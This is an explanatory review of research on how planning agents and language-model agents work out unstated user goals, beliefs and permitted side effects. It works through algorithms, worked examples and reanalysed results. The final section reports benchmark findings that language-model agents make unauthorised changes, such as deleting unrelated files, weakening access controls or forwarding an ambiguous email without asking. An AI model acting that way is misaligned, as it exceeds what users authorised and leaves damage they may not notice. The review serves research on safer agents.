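| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 14 of 25; 6.7 of 24 |
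| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.8 of 12; 9.8 of 12; 10.3 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

The largest saving was in a Rover problem with 69 unstated facts, where the agent didn't need to ask any questions. One Blocksworld result contains an error. Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 3.8 questions with a standard deviation of zero, but ten whole numbers that average 3.8 can't all be the same.

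Across the 25 problems, exhaustive questioning would take 598 questions, while the procedure took about 121, or 80% fewer. Thirteen of the problems passed the no-question test, and these account for 406 of the 477 questions avoided. In the other 12 problems, the agent still asked 121 of a possible 192 questions, or 63%. Most of the reduction therefore came from first checking whether the agent could deliver the whole expected end state, rather than from the order of the questions.

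Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the procedure helps most when there are many facts, because the gains were small in Blocksworld, where there are few. The Logistics results don't fit this well. Two problems with 13 unstated facts needed no questions, while three with 12 needed about ten each. The number of questions depended on whether the agent could achieve all of S.

The kind of mistake in the user's model probably explains much of this. Suppose a user in Driverlog forgets that a truck needs a driver, and so expects the package to arrive while the driver stays at the depot. The agent can have the driver deliver the package and walk back, so it doesn't need to ask. But if the user forgets that a truck leaves one place when it drives to another, they expect the truck to be in both places at the end. This is impossible, so the agent has to ask which place they care about. Similarly,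 a user in Blocksworld who forgets a delete effect may expect a moved block to be in both its old and new positions. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't report which deletions led to questions, so the results can't confirm this explanation.

It's also unclear how much the ranking contributed in the 12 problems where the agent did ask. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their procedure only with exhaustive questioning, not with an agent that asks in random order but stops by the same rules. Such an agent would save questions too. If a single fact stands in the way, a random order reaches it about halfway down the list on average. In the Rover problem with 55 unstated facts, a random order would take 28 questions, compared with 29.3 for the ranked order. In the Driverlog problem, it would take 12, compared with 14.1. The ranked order did better in one of the Elevators problems, where a random order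 would take 12.5 questions, compared with 6.7.

These comparisons would make the ranking look worse than it is if the agent had to rule out several facts before it could stop. A random order would then take longer, because the agent would have to reach the last of those facts. We can't tell whether the ranking helped without knowing how many facts the agent had to rule out in each problem. Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models instead of this procedure, so their results don't settle the question.

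In the experiment, the agent also never had to end by concluding that it couldn't satisfy the user, as it would in the tea example if the user insisted on the ladder. A plan always existed, because the true goal was always the original competition goal and the agent always had the original actions. Since the stated goal lacked only one fact, at most one answer in each run could be "yes". A user with several unstated wishes would say yes more often, and a "yes" to something the agent can achieve doesn't bring it closer to stopping with a plan.

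The procedure took less than five seconds on problems that needed no questions. The slowest of the other problems took about 35 seconds, with an average of 29.3 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider this fast enough for conversation, but no people took part, so the times don't include reading the questions and thinking about the answers.

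## What if the agent does not know what the user believes?

Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent simulates the user's plan in the user's model, so it needs both. In an example from Tulli and colleagues, the agent has neither. A tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist has never heard of the city's metro and expects to travel above ground, across the river and through the city centre. They want to see the centre but don't mention it, because they think every route goes there. Some roads are under construction, so the agent plans a metro journey, and the tourist arrives at the museum without seeing the centre.

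The agent can still work out what the tourist might have left unsaid if it has some idea of how they picture the city. It looks for bottleneck states, which every successful run must pass through. In the tourist's model, the river crossing and the city centre are both bottlenecks. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user wants the agent to visit but didn't mention. If the tourist doesn't mind how they cross the river, only the centre is an implicit subgoal.

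Bottlenecks cover wishes that the user believes will come true anyway, which the length of the user's plan can't reveal. But they miss wishes the user forgot to mention. For example, this method doesn't help a tourist who forgets to say they want to stop at a café if they know of a route without one.

Tulli and colleagues also assume that the user is wrong only about where actions lead. The agent and the user agree on the possible states, the actions, the starting point and the goal. The tourist can be mistaken about whether a road is open, but not about where they are starting from.

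### Collecting possible wishes

The agent starts with a set of candidate models, each describing one way the user might think the world works. For example, a tourist might believe that the only way across the river is a bridge, or that it is a ferry. The agent finds the bottlenecks in each model and pools them. If the user's real beliefs match one of the candidates, the pool contains every implicit subgoal.

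There may be infinitely many candidate models, because a user could give any probability to each outcome of an action. But bottlenecks depend only on which outcomes are possible, so the agent makes each model deterministic by splitting every action into separate actions, one for each outcome. If the tourist thinks a bus might go to the centre or might break down on the way, the new model has one action that leads to the centre and another that leads to the breakdown. The routes stay the same, so the bottlenecks do too. Models that differ only in their probabilities become identical, which leaves a finite number.

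The number of candidate models can still be enormous. A deterministic model of this kind is defined by which states lead directly to which others, so 16 states allow up to 2^256 models, or more than 10^77. Tulli and colleagues call the need for a candidate set a weak assumption, because the set could contain every possible model. But then every state would be a candidate wish, since for any place in the city there is some imaginable map on which all routes go through it. The agent has to know something about the user to narrow the set. In the experiments, it had between 5 and 20 candidate models.

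To find out whether a state is a bottleneck, the agent gives itself a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for passing through that state. Suppose reaching the museum earns 1 point and passing through the centre loses 2. If some route avoids the centre, the best policy is to take it, which has a positive value. If every route goes through the centre, any trip to the museum loses more points than it earns, so the best policy is not to go, which has a value of zero. The agent repeats this test for each state in each candidate model.

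### Finding what the agent can visit together

The agent then uses its own model to look for a policy that visits every state in the pool on the way to the goal. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it drops one state at a time and tries again, looking for the largest sets that a single policy can visit. Suppose the pool contains a closed bridge, the city centre and the old port. One metro line runs to the museum through the centre and another through the port, but no route passes through both. The largest achievable sets are then the centre alone and the port alone.

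For each set it tests, the agent builds a bigger MDP in which every state also records which places in the set the agent has visited. The agent earns a reward only if it reaches the goal after visiting all of them. Tracking these visits makes planning much harder, since with six places, 64 states become 4,096.

This test can fail when actions have uncertain outcomes. Tulli and colleagues state that if any policy is sure to visit all the places, then the optimal policy in the bigger MDP is too. An example worked by hand contradicts this. Suppose a taxi goes through the centre 90% of the time and otherwise takes a bypass straight to the museum. A bus always goes through the centre, but half the time it breaks down there and never reaches the museum. The bus meets the formal requirement, because every run that reaches the museum passes through the centre. But the taxi earns the reward more often,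 so the optimal policy takes the taxi. The agent sees that the taxi can miss the centre and wrongly concludes that it can't guarantee a visit.

The earlier preprint by Tulli and colleagues adds a penalty for reaching the goal without visiting all the places. In this example, the penalty solves the problem only if it is more than four times the reward. The error can lead to an extra question or make the agent report that a possible task is impossible, but it can't make the agent accept a policy that misses something. The example also shows that the formal requirement is weak, since a bus that strands the tourist half the time satisfies it.

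### Planning the questions

If the agent can't visit the whole pool, it has to ask about some of it. Write B for the bottlenecks it hasn't asked about, K for those the user has confirmed, and I_G for the true set of implicit subgoals. The expected cost of asking about a state s next is

Q((B, K), s) = C(s) + P(s ∈ I_G) × V(B \ {s}, K ∪ {s}) + P(s ∉ I_G) × V(B \ {s}, K)

C(s) is the cost of the question itself, and V is the expected cost of the questions that follow, if the agent chooses them as well as possible. V is zero if the agent can't achieve K, because then the task is impossible. It is also zero if the agent can achieve B and K together, because then it can go ahead. In all other cases,

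V(B, K) = min over s in B of Q((B, K), s)

Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent stops under the same conditions but ranks its questions only once, whereas this formula accounts for every possible series of future answers.

Tulli and colleagues solve this problem as a second MDP, the query MDP, in which the actions are questions. Each state has two lists, one of the bottlenecks the user wants and one of those they don't. Both lists start empty, and each answer adds an entry to one of them. If the questions end with a workable policy, the agent receives a small reward, which is larger when the route is shorter. This reward is always smaller than the penalty for one question, so the agent never asks an extra question just to find a shorter route.

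The solution is a query policy that gives the next question for any combination of earlier answers. Since the user may have confirmed a bottleneck, ruled it out or not yet been asked about it, ten bottlenecks allow 3^10, or 59,049, situations. To reduce this number, Tulli and colleagues remove every bottleneck state that the agent can never reach. If four of the ten are unreachable, 729 situations remain. The agent asks about the unreachable states first, in any order, and then follows the policy for the smaller MDP.

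### Should unreachable places come first?

Tulli and colleagues present a theorem that this shortcut never increases the expected number of questions. In their proof sketch, a "yes" means the user wants an unreachable place, so the task is impossible and the questions end at once. Only a "no" can lead to more questions. They argue that if the agent asks about somewhere else first, it will still have to ask about the unreachable place later, so asking about it now saves a later question whatever the answer is.

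The preprint specifies that "yes" and "no" are equally likely in the query MDP. The conference version leaves this out, and its formula allows any probabilities. The theorem holds when the two answers are equally likely. Until the agent asks about the unreachable place, a "no" about any other place can't end the questions. Asking about the unreachable place therefore has at least a 50% chance of ending them, while any other question has at most a 50% chance.

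The theorem can fail with other probabilities, as this hand calculation with invented numbers shows. Let u be the closed bridge, which the user wants to cross with probability 0.01. Let a be the centre and b the port. The agent can reach either one, but not both. The user wants each with probability 0.99, independently.

| First question | Calculation | Questions on average |
|---|---|---|
| u (unreachable) | 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.99) | 2.97 |
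| a (reachable) | 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.01) + 0.01 × 1 | 2.01 |

An agent that asks about u first almost always hears "no" and then has to ask about a and, nearly always, b. An agent that asks about a first usually hears "yes" to a and then "yes" to b, so it knows the task is impossible without asking about u. The proof sketch fails here because it assumes that the agent must eventually ask about the unreachable place.

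Starting with u can be worse even with less extreme numbers. If there is a 50% chance that the user wants each of a and b, starting with u is worse whenever the chance that they want u is below one in six. The way the agent builds its pool makes such low chances likely. Suppose the pool has 20 equally likely candidate models and u is a bottleneck in only one of them. Then u has at most a 5% chance of being an implicit subgoal, because an implicit subgoal is by definition a bottleneck in the user's own model. With u at 5% and the other two at 50%, starting with u takes 2.43 questions on average, while starting with a takes 2.25.

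Starting with u is still best in this example if the user is equally likely to want each of the three, whatever that likelihood is. The theorem is therefore a reasonable rule when the agent has no idea which places matter more. If it does have some idea, it would do better to solve the full query MDP using its estimated probabilities, provided it has enough computing power.

### Results on grids

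Tulli and colleagues tested the method on small grids with randomly placed obstacles. They used a plain maze, Four Rooms, in which doorways connect four quadrants, and two other worlds, one with puddles to avoid and one with rocks to collect or avoid. They compared their agent with one that asks about every bottleneck in the pool. The table gives each agent's average number of questions, with 20 candidate models and obstacles on 10% of the grid for the two smaller sizes.

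| World | 4-by-4 grid | 6-by-6 grid | 8-by-8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 against 3.9 | 3.8 against 6.8 | 3.2 against 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 against 3.7 | 3.2 against 3.7 | 3.2 against 3.2 |
| Puddles | 3.3 against 4.8 | 4.3 against 7.7 | 3.2 against 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 against 4.8 | 4.1 against 6.9 | 3.2 against 11.6 |

The agent asked 72% fewer questions in the 8-by-8 mazes, the largest reduction. In Four Rooms at the same size it asked no fewer, probably because there were so few bottlenecks that it had little to leave out.

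These figures are weak evidence for the size of the reduction. Each setting had only three runs, and the results varied widely. In the 4-by-4 mazes, for example, the average reduction was 22% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The identical results for three of the 8-by-8 worlds may not be independent, because if puddles and rocks change the rewards but not where the agent can go, they can't change the bottlenecks.

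Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For Four Rooms on the 4-by-4 grid, Tulli and colleagues list a reduction of 0%, with no variation between runs, although the average number of questions falls from 3.7 to 2.0. On the 8-by-8 grids, the agent that asks about everything asks exactly twice as many questions as there are listed human bottlenecks, 11.6 against 5.8 in the mazes and 3.2 against 1.6 in Four Rooms. Tulli and colleagues don't explain why. If 5.8 is the right number of questions for that agent in the mazes, the saving there drops from 72% to 45%.

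Computing time is a more serious obstacle. The 4-by-4 grids took two or three seconds, but on the 8-by-8 grids the pruning step alone took more than 300 seconds on a 64-core server. Pruning made the whole process at most about 5% faster on those larger grids, though in theory it offers an exponential saving. Six true-or-false facts can produce 64 states, and one of Mechergui and Sreedharan's Rover problems had 69 unstated facts in the expected end state alone. Most people in Tulli and colleagues' small user study preferred the robot that asked fewer questions, but they might not if they had to wait five minutes for its first question.

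More obstacles also slowed the method down. With 10 candidate models, finding the bottlenecks took less than two seconds when obstacles covered 10% of the grid. At 15%, it took 27 seconds in the maze, where narrow passages create more bottlenecks.

### Asking about beliefs instead of wishes

The agent could instead ask what the user believes, replacing the set of candidate models with a single one. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, describe a person who has worked with one robot and now gets a new one. The new robot must lower its torso and tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may topple over. The old robot didn't need to do either, and the new one doesn't know whether the person is aware that it must.

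If the robot doesn't know whether the user is aware of two preconditions, there are four possible user models, and with n such preconditions there are 2^n. Users may not think in terms of preconditions, so the robot gives them a small planning task, such as getting it from room A to room B. A user who answers "just move" doesn't know about either precondition, while one who lowers the torso first knows about that precondition.

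A single task may not be enough to tell some of the models apart. In Grover and colleagues' version of the example, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so someone who knows about both requirements can give the same answer as someone who knows only about the arm. The robot can avoid this by testing one belief at a time. It describes a situation in which the torso is already lowered and asks whether just moving to room B would work. A "no" can then only mean that the user knows about the arm.

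This method needs at most one question for each unknown. Grover and colleagues also combined some questions by asking for a whole plan, which can reveal more than a yes-or-no answer. They tested this in four planning domains, using the standard version of each domain in place of a user.

| Unknown conditions | Possible user models | Questions on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.7 to 3.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 5.4 to 5.6 |
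| 8 | 256 | 7.3 to 7.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3 to 9.4 |

Combining questions therefore saved less than one question on average. The number hardly changed when the researchers increased the number of objects in the Rover domain from 8 to 29, because the questions concern general rules about actions rather than particular objects. The robot can also prepare its questions in advance. But the method assumes that people answer with the best possible plan, and the researchers did not test it with real people.

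For a single task, asking about beliefs seems inefficient. The agent could ask nine questions about how the tourist pictures the city and still not know whether they want to see the centre. Many of the answers would make no difference to this trip. Asking makes more sense if the agent can reuse its model of the user's beliefs, but it would then have to notice when those beliefs change.

### Learning beliefs by watching

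If asking about beliefs takes too many questions, the agent might try to infer those beliefs from what people do. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to do this with simulated pedestrians. All 24 destinations on the map are open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe that three to five of them are closed. The network's input is a pedestrian's past and recent walks. If someone has stopped visiting a place, they may think it has closed.

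The network judged 76.1% of the beliefs correctly. A program that always guessed "this person thinks it's open" would do better, with at least 79% correct, because nobody in the simulation believes that more than five of the 24 places are closed. That program would never find a false belief, however, and the network did find some. Its F1 score for false beliefs, which combines how many it found with how often it was right when it reported one, was 33.3%. Even this result depended on training with the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

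False beliefs are hard to detect from behaviour because they show only when they change what someone does. A pedestrian who never wants coffee behaves the same whether or not they think the café is closed. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) identifies a similar problem with inferring desires from behaviour. It recommends targeted questions as a remedy and calls their potential "severely undertapped".

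Watching works better for beliefs about where things are. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot follow a simulated person around a house in which someone had moved most of the objects. The robot keeps one map of where it thinks the objects are and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. It updates the second map by estimating what the person could see along their path. On average, that map placed an object about 0.36 metres from where the person believed it was, and flaws in the simulator accounted for more than a third of that error.

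The robot assumes that people notice everything in their field of view, but real people don't. The method also covers only the locations of objects. A household robot could use it to infer that its owner hasn't seen the empty tea tin, but not that the owner thinks it can climb ladders. Nor could an agent use it to infer that a tourist has never heard of the metro.

### Learning beliefs through conversation

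People sometimes reveal what they believe by asking why something went wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions with a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm, without needing a full model of the user. When the user asks why the arm can't grasp "the greenish cup", a language model compares the question with the robot's records of objects and actions. It might find that the robot hasn't seen the cup, or that some precondition isn't met. The robot explains the difference, and the user can correct the robot if it is wrong.

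In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, the explanations were always right when the problem was a missing object, and right 79% of the time when it was an unmet precondition. Some of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, the language model sometimes mistook a kitchen cabinet, listed under its Ikea product name, for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the figure from 79% to 92%. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

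This approach relies on the user to notice a problem and ask about it. The tourist has nothing to ask about until the metro has taken them past the centre. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the robot can start the conversation itself when a person does something it didn't expect. If the tourist set off towards the bridge, for instance, the agent could ask why. The paper describes an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but it reports no results.

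Persona, a system presented in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), comes closer to what Tulli and colleagues' method needs because it estimates the probability of each of several user models. When a person finds an argument convincing, Persona raises the probability of the models that agree with it. It also adjusts for how each person tends to misjudge probabilities. The researchers tested it on data from 184 people who had debated with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue by how closely each matched their own. Persona predicted these rankings better than two older methods, although by the fifth round it had no clear advantage over simpler versions of itself.

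Tang and colleagues leave the use of this approach in planning to future work. Their participants chose among four opinions about a venue, which is much simpler than a full set of beliefs about what an agent can do. If the approach does carry over, the agent could use its probabilities to decide which bottleneck to ask about first, instead of assuming that both answers to a question are equally likely. Using them to discard unlikely models would save computing time but be riskier. If the agent discards the model that matches the user's real beliefs, it may never ask about the places that only that user takes for granted.

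## How can an agent find out which side effects are allowed?

An agent can avoid unwelcome side effects without knowing what the user believes, as long as it changes only what it has permission to change. The difficulty is deciding which permissions to ask for. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The other routes worth considering lead through a room of boxes to a closed door, d2, which the robot would have to open. It can reach the door by moving box b1, moving box b2, or taking a longer path around the boxes. The user hasn't said whether the robot may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the door. A box might contain something fragile, and an open door might let the cat out.

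Zhang and colleagues describe the world by its features, such as the state of the carpet or the position of a box. The agent sorts these features into three groups:

- Free features are those the agent knows it may change, such as its own location.
- Locked features are those it knows it must not change.
- Unknown features are those the user hasn't told it about.

To the user, every feature is either free or locked. The agent treats unknown features as locked until it hears otherwise. It looks for the best policy that never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

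This rule applies to the whole run, whereas Mechergui and Sreedharan's method considers only the final state. A robot that opens a door and then closes it leaves the final state unchanged but still breaks the rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a further category of "revertible" features, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end. This seems to fit how people think about permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care about whether they can undo an agent's action, as well as whether it matches what they wanted. But the extra category gives the agent more to ask about, since a user might let the robot open the door only if it closes the door afterwards.

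### Which permissions could matter

The room also contains a third box, b3, and another closed door, d3, but the robot never needs to ask about either. Permission to move b3 is useless if the robot would never choose to move it. The robot finds out which permissions could be useful by working out what it would do under different answers from the user. A policy is dominating if it is the best safe policy for some combination of free and locked features. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it.

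The robot first assumes that none of the unknown features are locked and finds the best route. It then locks the features that this route changes, looks for the next best route, and repeats these steps.

| Features assumed to be locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move b1, open d2 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Move b2, open d2 | b2, d2 |
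| Carpet, b1, b2 | Walk around the boxes, open d2 | d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | None | None |

Only the carpet, b1, b2 and d2 appear in the last column, so these are the only features worth asking about. Each can be locked or free, which gives 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only the five in the table. For example, if the carpet is free, the robot will cross it whatever the user thinks about the boxes and the door, so one plan covers eight combinations. The saving isn't always this large, and in the worst case the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature.

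### One question to improve a safe plan

Suppose the user has told the robot that it may open d2 but must keep off the carpet. The robot then has a safe plan, walking around the boxes, but this is the slowest of the four routes. It could ask about the boxes in the hope of finding a faster one. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent already has a safe plan and may ask the user only one question, about at most k features. The user then says whether each feature is free or locked.

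Let Q be the set of features the agent asks about, and F the set of unknown features that are really free. After the answer, the agent may change only the unknown features that are in both sets. Write u(Q, F) for the value of the best policy it can then follow. The maximum regret of asking about Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and F of [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)]

Here Q′ is any other question about the same number of features. Regret is how much better the agent would have done with the best alternative question, and MR(Q) is the worst-case regret. The agent asks the question with the smallest MR(Q), called the minimax-regret question.

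In an invented example, a robot has a safe route that takes 20 seconds. It could also take a route over carpets 1 and 2 in 10 seconds, over carpet 1 alone in 11 seconds, or over carpet 3 alone in 15 seconds. It may ask about two carpets.

| Question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best alternative | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | Only 3 is free | 20 s | 15 s | 5 s |
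| Carpets 1 and 3 | Only 1 and 2 are free | 11 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | Only 1 and 2 are free | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The robot should ask about carpets 1 and 3. A simpler method, Chain of Adversaries, would pick carpets 1 and 2 because they make up the fastest route. But carpet 2 saves only one second, while carpet 3 gives the robot an alternative if carpet 1 is locked.

The calculation doesn't need probabilities, which is convenient when the agent knows little about the user. But an unlikely case can determine which question the agent asks. If carpet 3 is almost certainly locked, asking about carpets 1 and 2 would be better on average.

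Scoring every possible question would take a long time, so the algorithm in the 2018 paper builds a shortlist of features. It scores one question, finds the route that makes that question look worst, and shortlists the features that this route changes. It repeats this with other questions about the shortlisted features until no new features turn up. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question overall is then among those the algorithm has considered.

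The algorithm was tested in 1,500 simulated trials. In each, a robot had to cross a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, without knowing which ones it was allowed to dirty. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square had a random one. The left column and top row never had carpets, so the robot always had a safe route. The algorithm chose questions as good as those from an exhaustive search of the relevant features, which became much slower as k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. Chain of Adversaries often matched the algorithm when k was small. The gap between these two methods was largest when k was four and all ten carpets were relevant, which allows 210 different questions.

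The main measure in this test was maximum regret, which the algorithm is designed to minimise, so it was almost certain to win. A fairer comparison used average regret and gave every carpet the same probability of being free. The algorithm still beat Chain of Adversaries, except when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

### Asking when no route is safe yet

The minimax-regret method improves an existing safe plan, so it can't help a robot that doesn't have one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) address this harder case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot asks about one feature at a time and can stop when it has a safe route to the switch or knows that there isn't one. It has an estimate of how likely each unknown feature is to be free, and it aims to ask as few questions as possible on average.

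In the 2020 version of the example, the robot can't walk around the boxes. It has three routes. One needs the carpet, one needs b1 and d2, and one needs b2 and d2. The task is impossible if every route needs at least one locked feature, so the robot can stop asking if it learns, for example, that the carpet and d2 are both locked.

There is a matching test for success. It relies on what Zhang and colleagues call irreducible infeasible sets, a term from linear programming for a group of constraints that can't all hold at once, although they could if any one of them were dropped. Here, an irreducible infeasible set is a group of unknown features that blocks every route if they are all locked, but leaves a route open if any one of them is free. The rest of this section calls them blocking sets. The example has two:

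- the carpet and d2
- the carpet, b1 and b2

The robot has a safe route once it knows that at least one feature in each blocking set is free. Permission to dirty the carpet is enough, because the carpet is in both sets. Otherwise, the robot needs permission to open d2 and to move one of the boxes.

Both tests are versions of the set-cover problem, in which each item covers some entries on a list and the aim is to cover the whole list with as few items as possible. A "yes" covers every blocking set that contains the feature the robot asked about, and a "no" covers every route that contains it. The robot succeeds if it covers all the blocking sets, and can report that the task is impossible if it covers all the routes. Unlike in ordinary set cover, the robot can't choose which list a question will help with, because that depends on the user's answer.

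### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two routes that share a feature. The navigation example has the same structure if the user has forbidden the carpet, because both remaining routes go through d2 and each also needs one of the boxes. Suppose d2 has a 0.5 chance of being free and each box has a 0.6 chance.

An obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe, then ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Each route has a 0.3 chance of being safe, so the robot can start with either. It asks about the box before the door. The table compares this with asking about the door first.

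| First question | What can happen | Chance | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door d2 | Door locked, so the task is impossible | 0.50 | 1 |
| Door d2 | Door free, b1 free | 0.30 | 2 |
| Door d2 | Door free, b1 locked, ask about b2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Box b1 | b1 free, ask about the door | 0.60 | 2 |
| Box b1 | b1 locked, b2 locked, so the task is impossible | 0.16 | 2 |
| Box b1 | b1 locked, b2 free, ask about the door | 0.24 | 3 |

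Starting with the door takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average, which is the best possible. Starting with the box takes an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.24, even though the box is more likely to be free. The door is the better first question because a "no" about it ends the questions at once, whereas no single answer about a box can end them.

To find the better question without working through every sequence of answers, Zhang and colleagues give each feature f a score:

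score(f) = p(f) × (share of blocking sets that contain f) + (1 − p(f)) × (share of routes that contain f)

Here p(f) is the probability that f is free, and both shares count only what the robot hasn't yet covered. In this example, one blocking set is the door alone and the other is the two boxes together. The door is in one of the two blocking sets and on both routes, so its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Each box is in one blocking set and on one route, so its score is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the door first.

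The score can also favor the wrong first question. If the door has a 0.9 chance of being free and each box only 0.1, the door scores slightly higher, at 0.55 against 0.5. But the task is probably impossible, and asking about the boxes is the quickest way to show that. Starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with a box takes 2.09. A second scoring method avoids this mistake by accounting for how likely the robot is to succeed at all. For each possible question, it estimates how many more the robot would have to ask after a "yes" and after a "no", which takes more computing.

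The paper also gives a shortcut for finding blocking sets, but it doesn't always work. The shortcut looks for sets that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose there are three routes, which need features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, and features 1 and 3. Any two of the three features form a blocking set, but no set shares exactly one feature with all three routes. A program that relied on the shortcut would have no blocking sets to cover, so it would conclude that a safe route exists before asking anything. It still wouldn't do anything unsafe, because it would find no permitted policy when it tried to plan one. Using the original definition of a blocking set avoids this problem.

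### How well the scores work

Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on 6-by-6 grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, all placed at random. Each carpet had its own random probability of being free, and they ran 200 trials for each setting. An agent using either score asked nearly as few questions as one using the best possible query policy, and fewer than one using a simpler method such as following the most likely route. With 14 carpets, finding the best policy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than computing either score. The second score was slightly slower to compute than the first but came closer to the best result.

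In another test, the carpets were either all fairly likely to be free or all fairly likely to be locked. Simpler methods did as well as the two combined scores in some cases, because a method can focus on covering the blocking sets if most carpets are free, and on covering the routes if most are locked. The combined scores did well across the whole range, while some of the other methods did well only in part of it.

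A larger test used a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, where finding every dominating policy could take too long. The robot searched for five seconds and chose its question from the routes and blocking sets it had found. Using the second score again brought the number of questions closest to the fewest that could have been enough. Cutting the search short may lead to a poorer question, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because it still checks its final plan against every locked and unknown feature.

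All the users in these tests were simulated, and the robot knew the true probability that each carpet was free. A real agent would have to estimate these probabilities. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a system that predicts which permissions people will give. Its predictions might serve as estimates. But the study found that people become much less willing to grant permissions after the agent makes a mistake, so the estimates would have to change over time.

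Like Mechergui and Sreedharan, Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's answers are independent. The agent could ask fewer questions if it took links between the answers into account. For example, the 2018 paper suggests asking about only one box if the agent knows that the same answer applies to all of them.

### Asking permission or predicting objections

Reasoning from the user's plan can fail if the agent is wrong about what the user believes, as with the pot that the user expected the robot to rinse. An agent that needs permission for every change avoids this mistake because it asks before dirtying a clean pot.

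However, the agent will also ask about changes that the user already expects and doesn't mind, such as a dirty carpet. An agent that understood the user's plan could skip those questions.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use the user's beliefs to avoid asking about side effects. The user specifies a reward function instead of a goal, and the agent works out which policies would maximize that reward if the user's beliefs about the environment were correct. Any state that one of these policies visits must be acceptable to the user, who would otherwise have chosen a different reward. States that none of them visits may be forbidden, so the agent looks for a policy that avoids them all and asks the user only if it can't find one. It takes a similar approach to states the user may want it to visit.

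Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on grids from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12. The agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. They also ran the 2018 minimax-regret method with every feature unknown, and it didn't solve any problem within 30 minutes because there were too many dominating policies to compute. This shows how badly the method can scale, but the comparison is uneven because the 2018 method is designed for a different task, improving a safe plan with one question. They didn't test the 2020 method, and their own agent started with a correct copy of the user's model.

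A permission rule protects only the features in the agent's description of the world, so a robot whose model doesn't include the cat may let it out. The agent also can't use the rule to learn what the user wants it to achieve. In the tea example, the robot could ask whether it may use the leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. A user who is glad to get rid of those leaves might say yes, and the robot could then make bad tea with them.

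### Permissions for language-model agents

Language model agents now face the robot's problem in offices and on people's computers. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for when a coding agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may not notice the damage because the task itself succeeded.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a rule much like that of Zhang and colleagues to email, calendar and ticketing tasks. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorised, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as a violation. If the request is ambiguous, the list is empty until the agent asks. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. Forwarding either one without asking is a violation, even if it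 is the one the user meant.

The study ran 11 models on 201 tasks and instructed them to ask if a request was ambiguous. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models may do better. The study also reports that 12.8% of successful runs included a violation, but its scoring counts ambiguous tasks as successful whatever the agent does. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

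When the researchers told three of the models to confirm their actions, violations fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. People also sometimes disagree about which changes are authorised. Human reviewers agreed that the agent needed to ask in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked.

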